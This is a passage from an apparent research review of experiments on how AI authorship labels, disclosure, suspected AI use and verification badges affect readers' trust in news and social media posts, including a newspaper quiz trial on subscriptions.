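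Lin and Zhang had picked true posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false posts that averaged between 1.5 and 2.5, so a notice that simply left people unsure, and drew all the ratings closer together, could produce much the same pattern. Four false posts on two topics are also too few to conclude that AI labels generally help rumours. Longoni and colleagues, whose participants rated dozens of headlines, found no similar effect.

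### What could reconcile the results

The results may differ partly because Long's experiment was less precise. If its participants had formed two equal groups and given one rating each, it would have reliably detected only differences above about 0.18 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely ratings vary. Longoni and colleagues' first experiment, which used more than 100,000 ratings, found an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations. Long's experiment could well have missed a penalty of that size, although its non-significant result makes a large one unlikely.

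The results also depend on what people are judging. Readers can check a short news item against what they already know, and its author's effort hardly matters to them. But people expect somebody to have put thought into a grade, a design or a story. This would explain why the penalty is small or absent for news but larger for a professor or a designer. The percentages come from different scales, so the penalties are only roughly comparable.

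Concealing AI use probably reduces trust separately from the use itself. In Long's experiment and in those of Schilke and Reimann, trust fell most when people found out about the AI late or from someone else. Late disclosure may also have increased the penalty reported in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026). Its 547 participants read a work email or a social media post about remote working from a person called "JT", and only afterwards learned whether it was written by JT alone, JT with AI, or AI alone. They considered both the AI-written and the AI-assisted versions less trustworthy, less authentic and less useful. They also said that people should disclose AI use, although those who do may be trusted less.

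People may also infer more from a label than it states. Sahebi and colleagues cite an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which an "AI-generated" label made people doubt headlines, including true ones written by humans. The participants assumed that a machine had produced the headlines without human oversight. Longoni and colleagues encouraged the same assumption by defining AI reporters as systems that work with little or no human intervention.

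If that were the whole explanation, mentioning a human's involvement should remove the penalty, but it did not for JT, for the prize-winning stories or in the experiments by Schilke and Reimann. Perhaps human oversight reassures people who worry about errors but not those who feel the writer took a shortcut. These experiments don't measure the two worries separately enough to tell.

There is only weak evidence that growing familiarity with AI explains the newer null results. Raj and colleagues found a penalty that persisted over 15 months, and Sahebi and colleagues still found one in a 2026 paper. Schilke and Reimann, writing for the University of Arizona, say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

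### When readers only suspect AI

Most posts carry no label, so how people respond to them depends on whether they suspect AI wrote them. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with expertise in machine learning to rate summaries of research papers. Some summaries were written by the papers' authors, some by a language model, and some by the authors with a model's edits. Readers who had to guess the source could not reliably identify it, although they felt confident.

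Readers gave better ratings to summaries they believed humans had written. By actual origin, the AI-edited versions did best and the fully AI-written ones worst. Many readers therefore liked AI-edited prose but rated a text lower when they suspected AI involvement. The ratings may also have influenced the guesses, because a reader who finds a summary dull may conclude that AI wrote it.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in its review of the field. Participants read Airbnb profiles written by humans, but some believed that AI had written them. This belief lowered their trust only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, which Jakesch and colleagues named the Replicant Effect. People who thought every profile came from AI had no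 reason to trust some less than others.

The Replicant Effect is the best support so far for the first link because real feeds mix AI and human content. The second experiment by Longoni and colleagues is consistent with it, since the penalty was nearly twice as large when participants saw AI and human headlines side by side. But even in the first experiment, participants had read that headlines might come from either source, so the two experiments don't cleanly compare a mixture with a uniform set.

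Readers who mistake a human post for AI-made content harm its writer. Suppose a feed has 50 human posts and 50 AI posts, and a reader suspects 40 of them of being AI-made. If the reader can only guess, about 20 of the suspected posts will be human. If each suspected post loses 10 points of trust out of 100, human posts and AI posts both lose 4 points on average. If the reader instead correctly suspects 30 AI posts and wrongly suspects 10 human ones, AI posts lose 6 points on average and human posts lose 2.

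Readers' mistakes about what is AI-made can even affect mainly human writers. In the later profile experiments by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, people took grammatical errors as a sign of AI, although the errors were more common in human profiles. A way to prove that a writer is human might therefore help a careful person with imperfect English more than it would hurt a fluent spammer.

### When a missing label reassures readers

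Labels can also raise trust in unlabelled material. When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more believable, which researchers call the implied truth effect. According to Mitrevska and colleagues, this happens even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. The evidence they cite concerns warnings on disputed claims, and AI labels may work differently because they don't indicate whether a post is true.

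It is reasonable to infer that an unlabelled post has a human author if the platform labels most AI-made posts. Suppose that AI made 30 of 100 posts. If the platform labels 24 of these, then 6 of the 76 unlabelled posts are AI-made, and a reader who assumes they all have human authors will be wrong about 8% of the time. If it labels only 6, then 24 of the 94 unlabelled posts are AI-made, and the reader will be wrong about 26% of the time, compared with 30% if there were no labels.

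The disclosure penalty makes the second case more likely. Users who label their AI-assisted posts lose trust, which gives others a reason not to disclose their AI use and to benefit from seeming human. Partial labelling could make an unlabelled anonymous post more believable than before, contrary to the prediction that synthetic content will make anonymous posts worthless.

The implied truth effect also complicates the results of Lin and Zhang. Their participants saw posts with and without the notice, and no group saw only posts without it. Some of the 0.21-point difference between labelled and unlabelled true posts could therefore come from higher ratings for the unlabelled ones. For false posts the difference went the other way, so the implied truth effect can't explain the crossover. To find out whether labels change trust in unlabelled posts, researchers have to compare the unlabelled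 posts in a feed where some posts are labelled with the same posts in a feed without any labels.

### When people doubt genuine evidence

The liar's dividend is the advantage a guilty person gains when the public knows that AI can fabricate evidence. They can call a genuine recording fake and hope that enough people believe them. In 2018, the Japanese official Junichi Fukuda tried a weak version of this by saying he could not recognise his own voice, and failed. The advantage grows as people become more willing to doubt authentic material, even if no fake has ever deceived them.

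*Echoes of Doubt* reports an experiment from November 2023, in which Tulin and colleagues assigned 897 Canadian adults to one of three groups. One group watched a two-minute video showing how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a false story that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Another watched a video of the same tools making a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. The third saw no video. Everyone then looked at eight news items, four genuine and four made with AI, and said whether each event had happened.

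The Putin video raised the odds of answering "no" by 16% compared with no video. Someone who would otherwise reject half of the items would reject about 54% after seeing it. The researchers found no sign that the increase was limited to the false items, and people became no better at telling true items from false ones. Many wrote that the video had scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore".

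This is the general cynicism that the first link allows for, but the evidence for it is fragile. The main analysis treated each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people, which can make a result look more certain than it is. A second analysis, which gave each person a single score for their tendency to answer "fake", found no reliable difference between the groups. The potato video produced nearly as large an increase as the Putin video, though it was not statistically significant either. The experiment therefore can't establish whether the warning about disinformation caused the increase or whether any demonstration of AI would have had the same effect.

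It also doesn't include anyone falsely claiming that a recording is fake. A guilty politician has an obvious motive to make that claim, and the public may discount the denial for that reason, as it did with Fukuda. An experiment to measure the liar's dividend itself would show everyone the same genuine recording and vary only whether the accused person calls it fake.

### Why a named alternative is missing

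Most of these experiments did not identify the human author. Longoni and colleagues referred only to "a human reporter" and did not name the news outlet. Most of the creative-writing experiments described the supposed human author as "a participant in a prior study". JT had initials but no surname or history, and Lin and Zhang removed usernames and profile pictures.

When participants preferred a human source to AI, the human was therefore often a stranger. This is at least as consistent with the prediction that people will value confirmed humans who stay unnamed as with the prediction that they will turn to known individuals.

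Raj and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of naming an author. In several experiments, they gave the supposed author, whether AI or human, a name and a gender, and sometimes a picture. This widened the penalty for AI authorship in one experiment with 864 participants, but not in two close replications with just over 900 participants each. If a name had helped humans much more than AI, the penalty should have grown each time. But a name that helped both equally would have left the penalty unchanged, so the comparison doesn't show how much a human writer gains by signing.

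A direct test would show people signed and unsigned human posts and remind only half of the participants about AI. Suppose that without the reminder, people rate their trust in the unsigned post at 60 out of 100 and in the signed one at 65. If the reminder lowers these ratings to 50 and 60, the advantage of a name has doubled from 5 points to 10. If it lowers them to 50 and 55, people have become more suspicious of both posts, but the advantage is still 5 points.

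## Experiments on names, bylines and verification badges

Testing the second link, that suspicious readers favour identifiable people, requires comparing signed and unsigned text. The design of one experiment on bylines did not allow this comparison, although at least one news report says the experiment made it.

### Bylines without a name

Alyssa Appelman and Steve Bien-Aimé of the University of Kansas, with two colleagues from other universities, gave 269 American adults a news story about the safety of aspartame, an artificial sweetener. Only the byline varied, crediting a staff writer, AI alone, or a staff writer with an AI "tool", AI "assistance" or AI "collaboration". The University of Kansas' *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved* lists all five versions, and none names a person.

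Mentioning AI lowered the credibility of the source and the author. But readers who saw only "written by staff writer" also thought that AI had done some of the work, because the byline didn't name anyone. Dolan (2025), in *Readers struggle to understand AI’s role in news writing, study suggests*, adds that some of them suspected an attempt to hide AI authorship. If this reaction is common, human journalists whose outlets don't print their names could also lose credibility.

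The experiment may exaggerate the reaction. According to Dolan, participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI before they read the story, so AI was already on their minds. They also had to say what percentage of the work AI had done, which encourages answers above zero.

*News bylines and perceived AI authorship* (Jia, Appelman and colleagues, 2024), one of two papers on the same experiment, reports that the higher the percentage of an article participants attributed to AI, the less credible they found it. As in the experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, suspecting AI may have made the article seem less credible, or doubts about the article may have led participants to suspect AI. Some participants thought the writing was poor and concluded that AI must have been involved, even when the byline credited only a human.

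The experiment does not show that a name would have helped, and Dolan lists the lack of a named author among its limitations. Yet a press account, *Readers more likely to distrust news from AI articles*, states that adding a name gave readers a more positive outlook, followed by a comment from Bien-Aimé about "humanness". Readers' responses in the experiment depended on how much of the work they thought a human had done, and an unnamed human could have done all of it.

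Much of the wider research also compares "a human" with "AI". Wang and Huang combined 30 such experiments in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* and found that machine authorship slightly lowered credibility. *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic* (2026), an experiment with 820 people, found no reliable difference on nine of eleven outcomes, and the other two favoured human authors.

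Participants in *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) trusted human journalists more than AI ones but also thought them more biased, which suggests that identifying a person could backfire. Readers may infer a writer's sympathies from a name as well as learn who is responsible, so naming the writer could drive away some readers and attract others.

A limited search found no experiment that varies both whether readers suspect AI and whether they can identify the author, though Raj and colleagues' experiments with named authors came close. The best substitute is research on verification badges. These studies keep the name on a post the same and vary whether a platform appears to have checked it.

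### Badges on unfamiliar accounts

A verification badge is a mark, often a blue tick, that a platform puts next to an account's name after checking its owner in some way. Twitter, now X, introduced badges in 2009 after a rise in impostor accounts.

*Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a verification badge makes people more willing to act on a post, in experiments with 748 people in 2017 and 2,041 in 2018. In the second experiment, each participant saw one invented tweet with a tick, with the words "Verified account", or with neither. The tweet reviewed a restaurant, warned about bacteria in soda fountains, linked coffee to heart disease or predicted higher grocery bills. Participants then said how it would affect their behaviour, such as whether they would be more or less likely to eat at the restaurant.

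Of those who saw a tick or the words, 53.4% leaned towards acting on the tweet, compared with 51.2% of those who saw neither, a difference that could easily be chance. The badge also had no clear effect on willingness to share the tweet. It made no visible difference even among participants who noticed it.

Other information about the source mattered just as little. The coffee tweet did no better from "Mark Shields, MD" than from "Mark Shields", and the grocery tweet did about as well from a couple as from a trade association.

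The second experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect, but it could have missed a small benefit from the tick. By a rough conversion, its margin of error includes gains of up to about 0.15 standard deviations, twice the AI penalty that Longoni and colleagues found for headlines.

All the accounts were fictional, so participants could learn from a badge only that Mark Shields was really Mark Shields. This resembles a new account whose owner's legal name has been checked. The cheap-pseudonym and costly-signalling theories predict a large gain from verification in that case, while the variance model predicts none at first. The results fit the variance model better, although participants may not have thought about what a verified owner has to lose.

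Real doctors also gained little from a verification badge. In *Social Media Authentication and Users’ Assessments of Health Information*, Neely and Witkowski (2024) showed 534 social media users in Florida two genuine posts by doctors, one about COVID-19 vaccines and one about measles vaccines. For each post, they removed the badge for a random half of the participants.

Of the people shown the badge, 58.3% were confident that the COVID-19 post was accurate, compared with 55.2% of those not shown it. For the measles post, the figures were 59.9% and 54.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with about 267 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 3 to 5 points. The badge also didn't make people significantly more likely to follow the doctors.

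Politics had a much larger effect. The odds that a registered Republican trusted the measles post were about a quarter of a Democrat's, after adjusting for other differences such as age and trust in health officials. Proof that the author is a doctor may not make a post more credible to someone who distrusts the medical establishment.

### What people think a badge proves

A badge on X meant something different in August 2023, when Neely and Witkowski ran their survey, than it had in 2018. In *I can say I’m John Travolta…but I’m not John Travolta*, Powers, Gravel and colleagues (2024) tracked the verification rules of eight platforms from April 2022. At first, all eight gave badges only to notable people and organisations, charged nothing and relied on government documents, though YouTube asked for these only when it thought they were needed.

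After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company began selling badges to anyone for $8 a month in November 2022, without checking identity. Impostors with badges soon appeared, and Twitter suspended the scheme after two days. It returned in December with a phone check. For several months, readers could tell the old and new badges apart only by opening an account's profile. In February 2023, Facebook also opened its badges to anyone who paid, but it kept checking government documents.

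Many users didn't know about these changes. Powers and colleagues cite a survey by Xiao and colleagues in which most of the 299 American adults wrongly believed that Twitter still verified badge holders' identities. In 2023, Powers and colleagues surveyed 1,600 Americans themselves, asking half to explain Twitter's badge and half to explain Facebook's.

| What participants mentioned | Twitter | Facebook |
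|---|---|---|
| The platform confirms who the owner is | 25.1% | 54.2% |
| The owner has to pay | 56.0% | 10.4% |
| The check is there to keep out bots | 18.4% | 18.3% |
| Only notable accounts qualify | 10.8% | 19.3% |

Understanding of Twitter's badge may have improved since the survey by Xiao and colleagues, although the two surveys measured it differently. Participants knew less about Facebook's newer rules. One admitted to "kind of blindly" trusting that the platform had done its job.

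The third row is relevant to the prediction that audiences will value sources who are confirmed to be human but stay unnamed. Nearly a fifth of participants already thought of badges as a way to distinguish humans from bots, which is closer to proof of personhood than to identity verification. However, no participant in these experiments saw a badge that certified only that the account's owner was human, so the results don't show how much trust such a badge would earn.

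### When readers know how strict the check is

Powers and colleagues also tested whether badges influence belief. They showed participants two contradictory posts, only one of which had a badge. In one pair, two accounts claimed to be the same fictional police department and disagreed about whether there was a bomb threat in the town. In the other, two fictional doctors disagreed about whether coffee was linked to an invented disease.

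Of the participants, 43.9% thought the verified account was more likely to be right, and 24.1% thought the unverified one was. The rest said it could be either. The badge was assigned at random, so the two shares would have been roughly equal if it had no influence. The badge therefore swayed people in this experiment, although Vaidya and colleagues had found no effect.

The task probably explains much of the difference. People choosing between two similar strangers will use any clue they have, but people reading a single post can judge its content. Choosing between conflicting posts resembles an emergency more than ordinary scrolling, because in an emergency rival claims circulate and users have little time to check them.

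The results were almost identical for Twitter and Facebook posts, although Facebook's verification process was much stricter. The researchers then tested whether strictness matters when people know about it. They gave each participant a hypothetical set of rules for the badge and asked about the same two posts again.

| Rule that participants read | Favoured the verified account | Alternative rule | Favoured the verified account |
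|---|---|---|---|
| Only well-known people and organisations can apply | 80.8% | Anyone can apply | 69.3% |
| Owners must submit a government document | 78.0% | Owners confirm a phone number or email address | 72.0% |
| The badge is free | 76.8% | The badge costs a monthly fee | 73.2% |

The first two differences were statistically reliable, but the third was not. All the percentages are far above the original 43.9%, but the researchers warn against making that comparison because their questions had already drawn attention to the badge.

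The row on documents comes closest to measuring the value of traceability itself, because a government document ties an account to a particular person or organisation much more firmly than a phone number does. It added only 6 points. Restricting badges to well-known accounts added nearly twice as much, perhaps because the badge then showed participants that the account already had a reputation. An ordinary person who shows a platform their passport would get only the smaller benefit.

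Participants also had mixed feelings about the rule that most increased belief, which let only well-known accounts apply for badges. Of those who read about this rule, 18.9% suggested opening badges to everyone, and one said the restriction "stinks of elitism".

### Verified names and verified expertise

Readers of a stranger's medical claim might care more about whether the author knows medicine than about the author's name. Geels, Graßl and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of information in *Virtual lab coats*. In August 2021, they showed 525 people in Britain a tweet from an unknown account. The account had no badge, a badge confirming the owner's identity, or a badge confirming that the owner worked at University College Hospital. The tweet contained either the coffee warning or the grocery prediction from the earlier American experiments.

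At first sight, the identity badge made the coffee warning more credible but had no clear effect on the grocery prediction. The hospital badge made both more credible, although working in a hospital doesn't qualify someone to predict food prices. Geels and colleagues call this the virtual lab coat effect. They also acknowledge that the coffee warning was inaccurate, so both badges made people more likely to believe a false health claim.

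Geels and colleagues criticise Vaidya and colleagues for measuring willingness to act or share instead of asking directly about belief. Their own results support the criticism, since the identity badge raised belief in the coffee warning without clearly raising willingness to share it. Willingness to act can also differ from belief, because someone may accept that coffee is risky and keep drinking it.

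The effect was not robust, however. In December 2022, the researchers recruited another 590 people and analysed answers from 491. This time, the posts came from an unspecified platform and made accurate claims, one about screening for a heart condition and the other about cyberattacks on connected cars. They also tested a signature, placed below the post, that stated the author's verified expertise.

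Participants rated each post twice, the second time after reading what the badges and signatures meant. The table shows how much each cue changed a post's credibility, compared with a post that had none. The figures come from the researchers' statistical model, in which 0 means no difference.

| Cue | Medical post, first look | Medical post, after explanation | Cybersecurity post, first look | Cybersecurity post, after explanation |
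|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | −0.24 | **1.13** | −0.20 | **1.21** |
| Medical badge | 0.09 | **2.01** | 0.24 | **1.62** |
| Medical signature | 0.61 | **2.00** | −0.32 | 0.52 |

Only the figures in bold are clear effects. Before the explanation, no cue clearly changed belief in either post. After it, verified identity increased belief in both posts, and the medical badge increased belief even in the post about cars. The signature had no clear effect on the car post, possibly because it stated the expertise more explicitly or because its unfamiliar design made people think about whether it was relevant.

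The explanation may have inflated these effects, because participants who read about badges and then answer the same questions again can easily guess that the badge should matter. The second ratings therefore show how people respond when something draws their attention to verification, as public concern or a platform's campaign might.

Geels and colleagues report that the gap often arose because participants lowered their ratings of posts without any verified information, not only because they believed verified authors more. The strong claim about identifiable authors requires such a drop, but participants were far from rejecting these posts completely, and an explanation of badges caused the drop rather than exposure to synthetic content. Participants also couldn't see how unverified authors had performed in the past, as they might with a long-standing pseudonymous account.

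### "This is really them" and "this is true"

A verification badge can confirm who owns an account, but the owner may still be mistaken or lying. Most people can explain this difference. When Vaidya and colleagues asked participants what Twitter's badge meant, 74.3% correctly said that it confirmed who owned the account, and only 5.9% said that verified accounts were more trustworthy sources. In the survey by Powers and colleagues, fewer than 4% described the badge as a sign of reliability.

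Yet people in Geels and colleagues' second experiment rated posts as more credible immediately after reading that the badge verified only identity. Geels and colleagues treat this as a reasoning error, and it can be one, especially when a hospital job makes someone seem more reliable about cars. But identity can also be legitimate evidence, because an impostor may be more likely to lie and a real person may have more to lose.

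The strength of this evidence depends on what the real person would know. Suppose half of the unverified accounts using a police department's name are fake. If real police accounts are right about bomb threats 95% of the time and fake ones 10% of the time, an unverified alert has about a 53% chance of being true. A reliable badge raises that chance to 95%. Now suppose half of the unverified accounts claiming to belong to doctors are fake, but real doctors are right about a disputed coffee study 60% of the time and fake ones 50% of the time. A reliable badge then raises the chance that a claim about the study is true only from 55% to 60%.

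Participants in the study by Powers and colleagues seem to have reasoned this way. After they read the rules for the badge, the odds of a stronger preference for the verified account were about four times as high for the police posts as for the doctors' posts. Both police accounts claimed to be the same department, so proof that one was genuine meant the other was probably fake, whereas both doctors could be real and still disagree.

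Synthetic content makes impersonation easier, so verification should gain the most value for sources with special knowledge, including institutions such as a police force reporting an emergency or a company announcing its results. An individual eyewitness may also have special knowledge, but readers also need evidence that the person was at the scene, which a verified name does not provide.

### Trust cues alongside synthetic content

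The badge experiments date from 2017 to 2023, and none varied whether participants were thinking about AI. Two studies from 2026 put information about the source alongside synthetic content, but both were small and neither tested the effect of a person's name.

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 Americans to act as content moderators and mark any parts of 20 speech recordings that sounded artificial. Five recordings were genuine, five were wholly synthetic and ten mixed the two. Participants had a 50% chance of seeing the line "This originates from a verified source" with each recording, regardless of whether the speech was real.

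Participants marked only 8.3% of the wholly synthetic speech. The label had no reliable overall effect on how much synthetic speech they caught or how they rated the recordings' quality. They spent about 32 seconds less on recordings with the label, which may mean it reassured them a little, but they also added and then removed marks more often.

This is weak evidence against source labels in general. Participants had to listen for signs of fakery, so they had good reason to concentrate on the sound. The label also didn't identify the source or the verifier, and nobody asked participants whether they believed the speaker.

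LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, tested more detailed disclosures in a prototype social media feed. Creators who use AI can say which parts of an image they changed and why, and attach the original image and their instructions to the AI. Each creator's profile shows how many of their posts involve AI and how many of those they disclosed. Fifteen creators tried making these disclosures, and 15 viewers each judged nine posts about a conflict between the United States and Iran.

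The viewers judged the honesty of a disclosure separately from the truth of the image, much as other participants had judged a badge separately from the truth of a post. In 26 of their 135 judgements, they were comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the image's authenticity. For one AI-generated image of a world leader, their average rating was 3.53 out of 5 for comfort with the disclosure and 1.73 for trust in the image. One viewer said that AI-generated content deserved less trust "even if it's proactively disclosed".

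Even creators with honest intentions made inaccurate records. They described the same edits in different ways, and one selected "audio cleanup" for three still images. For an image that came with no original, nine of the 15 creators attached a source image, and three added links to AI conversations from other tasks. A detailed production record can look convincing and still be wrong. The prototype's software for detecting AI images checked only whether AI had been used, not whether the creator had described its use correctly.

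The profiles may be the more promising part. Eleven of the 15 viewers agreed that the profiles helped them assess a creator's reputation, and 14 said the profiles influenced their trust in the creator's posts. Pseudonymous creators could build this kind of record too, since it doesn't require a legal name. But every viewer had access to the profiles, so there was no comparison group, and the study can't show whether a good record raises trust or how it would compare with a verified name.

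## Experiments that measure visits, subscriptions and sign-ups

A few experiments have measured visits, subscriptions or sign-ups, or at least what people intended to read, rather than trust alone. The experiment at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* is by far the largest with published results, and it found that trust fell but visits rose.

### A quiz that most readers failed

The economist Filipe Campante thought of the experiment while reading about deepfakes before an election. In an interview quoted in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, he reasoned that scarcity would make trustworthiness valuable, and wondered whether people who struggle to tell real from fake would pay more for news they trust. One of the four researchers, Felix Hagemeister, is a data scientist at the newspaper, which gave the team access to its readers.

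Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper invited people to take a short picture quiz, emailing subscribers and showing a pop-up to 1% of its website's visitors. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 16,195 were subscribers. Campante and colleagues randomly assigned about half of them to look at three pairs of pictures and say whether AI had generated the left one, the right one, both or neither. The other half saw only real pictures and were asked which countries the pictures came from.

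People who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Only about 2% of them got all three right. The comparison group got 88% of the answers right.

The comparison quiz controls for the possibility that taking any quiz brings people back to a website, but it doesn't fully control for the experience of failing one. About two-thirds of the people who took the AI quiz rated its difficulty at 5 or 6 out of 6, compared with fewer than 2% of those who took the comparison quiz. People in the comparison group who found their quiz harder behaved much like those who found it easy, which slightly eases this concern.

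The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. That was only 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6, because the average was already above 5. Trust fell for all six sources in the survey: the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF (rated together), the tabloid *Bild*, X, Instagram and TikTok. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s rating fell by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 3, equivalent to about one reader in 50 lowering their rating by one point.

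Campante and colleagues put the fall in trust at 0.1 standard deviations in their 2025 abstract, but at 0.05 in their slides from July 2026. The two figures may describe different measures. Dividing the estimates in the slides by the standard deviation of the answers gives a fall of 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations for each of the six sources and about 0.09 for an index of all six.

### More visits and fewer cancellations

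The researchers could link about 6,000 of the quiz-takers to their records on the newspaper's website. The table shows how those who took the AI quiz differed from the comparison group.

| Outcome | Difference after the AI quiz | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per day, first 3 days | +0.114 | Yes |
| Visits per day, first 14 days | +0.067 | Borderline |
| Visits per day, days 16 to 20 | +0.033 | No |
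| Still subscribed after 2 months | +0.4 percentage points | No |
| Still subscribed after 5 months | +1.2 percentage points | Yes |

Readers in the tracked group made about 4.7 visits a day, so the gain in the first three days was about 2.5%, or one extra visit for every three readers over those three days. Given the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 5%.

The effect on subscriptions is larger in relative terms. After five months, about 4.1% of the comparison group had cancelled, compared with about 2.9% of those who took the AI quiz, so the quiz cut cancellations by nearly a third. But with about 3,000 people in each group, the difference is only about 37 subscriptions. Campante and colleagues estimate that better retention is worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. Thirty-seven subscriptions could not bring in that much, so the estimate must assume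 that the effect would extend to many more subscribers.

The difference in subscriptions kept growing after the extra visits had faded. One possible reason is that people can often leave only when their subscription comes up for renewal, so a change of mind in March may not show until summer.

Retention is also the better measure of what readers value, because paying for another month takes more commitment than a click. Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026) warn in *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, a review of the economics of online news, that people may impulsively click on things that do little for them in the long run.

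But the quiz did not make readers willing to pay more, a possibility Campante had wondered about. The average amount they said they would pay hardly changed, and the margin of error rules out a rise of more than about 1.5%. The newspaper kept more of its customers at the existing price.

The researchers also tested other explanations for the extra visits. These visits were not to the newspaper's survey pages or to articles about AI, and they did not come through social media. The results were similar when the comparison was with people who had taken no quiz, so the quiz about countries had probably not driven readers away, although this comparison was not randomised.

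### How far the newspaper result reaches

About 94% of the quiz-takers already subscribed, and nearly half were 60 or older. On average, they rated their trust in the newspaper at about 2.9 out of 3. The experiment shows how loyal customers respond to a reminder that fakes are hard to spot, but not whether the reminder would persuade people who don't subscribe. They are most of the market, since only one in five Americans pays for any online news, according to Capozza and colleagues.

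Even within this group, the gain came from the most frequent readers. Heavy readers, who averaged 11.5 visits a day, added about a quarter of a visit. Light readers, who came about once every three days, added none, although their concern about misinformation had risen just as much. The margin of error for light readers is about 20% of their usual visits, so a 2.5% gain would have been too small to detect. They contributed almost nothing to the total gain, but they may still have responded to the quiz.

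*AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), the trial's public registration, lists two comparisons planned in advance, one between heavy and light readers and one by how well people did on the quiz. The slides report a comparison similar to the second, by how hard people found the quiz. Those who found it hard made more visits and were more likely to stay subscribed, while those who didn't showed no clear change. This fits the idea that when people fail to spot fakes, they turn to a source that can. But people who find such quizzes hard may differ in other ways, and the researchers note that they could not randomise difficulty.

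The gain in visits was clear only among readers with less interest in politics. The registration did not include this split, so the finding is best treated as a hypothesis for further work to test.

A secondary survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no effect on concern or trust. Its margin of error excludes an effect on concern as large as the original one. The slides list the survey under longer-run outcomes, which suggests that the earlier concern had faded rather than that a new quiz had failed to raise it. Trust in the newspaper could hardly have risen, since almost everyone in that sample gave it the top mark.

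The quiz also came from the newspaper, which promotes itself with the line "The truth cannot be generated. Only investigated." Some readers may have stayed because the newspaper seemed to care about the problem, so a quiz from another outlet might not have helped it. The experiment raised awareness of synthetic content for a few minutes rather than exposing readers to it for years.

A second trial could settle some of this. Campante and colleagues (2025) registered it as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, with about 100,000 of the newspaper's subscribers, and soon raised the number to 150,000. One third would get an email with an article that teaches readers to spot deepfake videos and includes a quiz. Another third would get an email with a different article, and the rest would get no email. Comparing the first two groups would separate the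 effect of the deepfake lesson from the effect of getting an email from the newspaper. The registry lists the trial as completed in October 2025 but gives no results, and the July 2026 slides don't mention it. Any results would again cover only existing subscribers to one newspaper.

### When readers suspect the outlet itself

Pictures in a quiz had fooled the Munich readers, but nobody suggested that the newspaper printed such pictures. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the doubtful picture is the outlet's own.

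Researchers asked 2,870 British adults to read a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. A random quarter saw the original agency photograph with its credit, and another quarter saw it without the credit. The rest saw a closely matched picture made with OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, with or without a label saying so. Participants then chose whether to receive the outlet's weekly newsletter, and only afterwards said whether they thought AI had made the picture.

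| Picture | Thought AI had made it | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, credited | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

The last column shows the randomised result. Neither the AI image nor the label reliably changed how many people wanted the newsletter, and the researchers calculate that they would have detected an effect larger than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points.

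In the middle column, nearly half of the people who saw a genuine, uncredited news photograph said that AI had made it, about the same share as for the unlabelled fake. They had to answer yes or no, so many were presumably guessing, but being genuine evidently did little to make a photograph more believable.

People who thought AI had made the picture were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, whichever picture they had seen. They also rated the outlet as less accurate and less trustworthy. Adena and colleagues conclude that belief drives behaviour. They may be right, but they did not randomise belief, so dislike may have led to suspicion instead, as it may have in the experiment by Akpinar and colleagues. The question about AI also came after the newsletter choice, so some people who had just turned the newsletter down may have said AI made the picture to justify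 their decision.

The paper also reports that the AI image raised demand by about 10 points among people who misjudged the picture's origin and lowered it by about as much among those who judged correctly. This follows from the first finding. Among people who misjudged, those shown the AI image thought it was real, and those shown the photograph thought it was AI-made. Among people who judged correctly, these beliefs were reversed, so the difference in demand was reversed too.

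Labelling the AI image made more people think it was AI-made, which gave the researchers some random variation in belief. When they used only this variation, suspicion still lowered ratings of the outlet, but the estimate for sign-ups was too imprecise to be useful. The method also assumes that the label affects readers only by changing whether they think the picture is AI-made, but at least one participant took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article.

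Even if suspicion caused the entire 10-point gap in sign-ups, we would still expect a null result. The label on the AI image raised the share of suspicious readers by about 6 percentage points. If each of those additional suspicious readers became 10 points less likely to sign up, the overall sign-up rate would fall by about 0.6 points, far less than the experiment could detect.

A newsletter sign-up is also a rather weak sign of trust. Signing up was free, and fewer than 2% of participants mentioned trust or credibility when they explained their choice, while nearly half mentioned curiosity or novelty.

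In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people in a laboratory in the Netherlands read short news articles, all made with some help from ChatGPT. After each session, participants said whether they would take out a hypothetical paid subscription to the fictional outlet that published the articles. Detailed notices about AI use lowered both trust and subscriptions, while one-line notices made little difference to either.

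The detailed notices described what the AI had done, said that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. Readers trusted the text less even after learning that somebody was answerable for it. About two-thirds still preferred the detailed version. The sample was small, and everyone read the articles without notices first, so tiredness or growing suspicion may explain part of the fall in trust.

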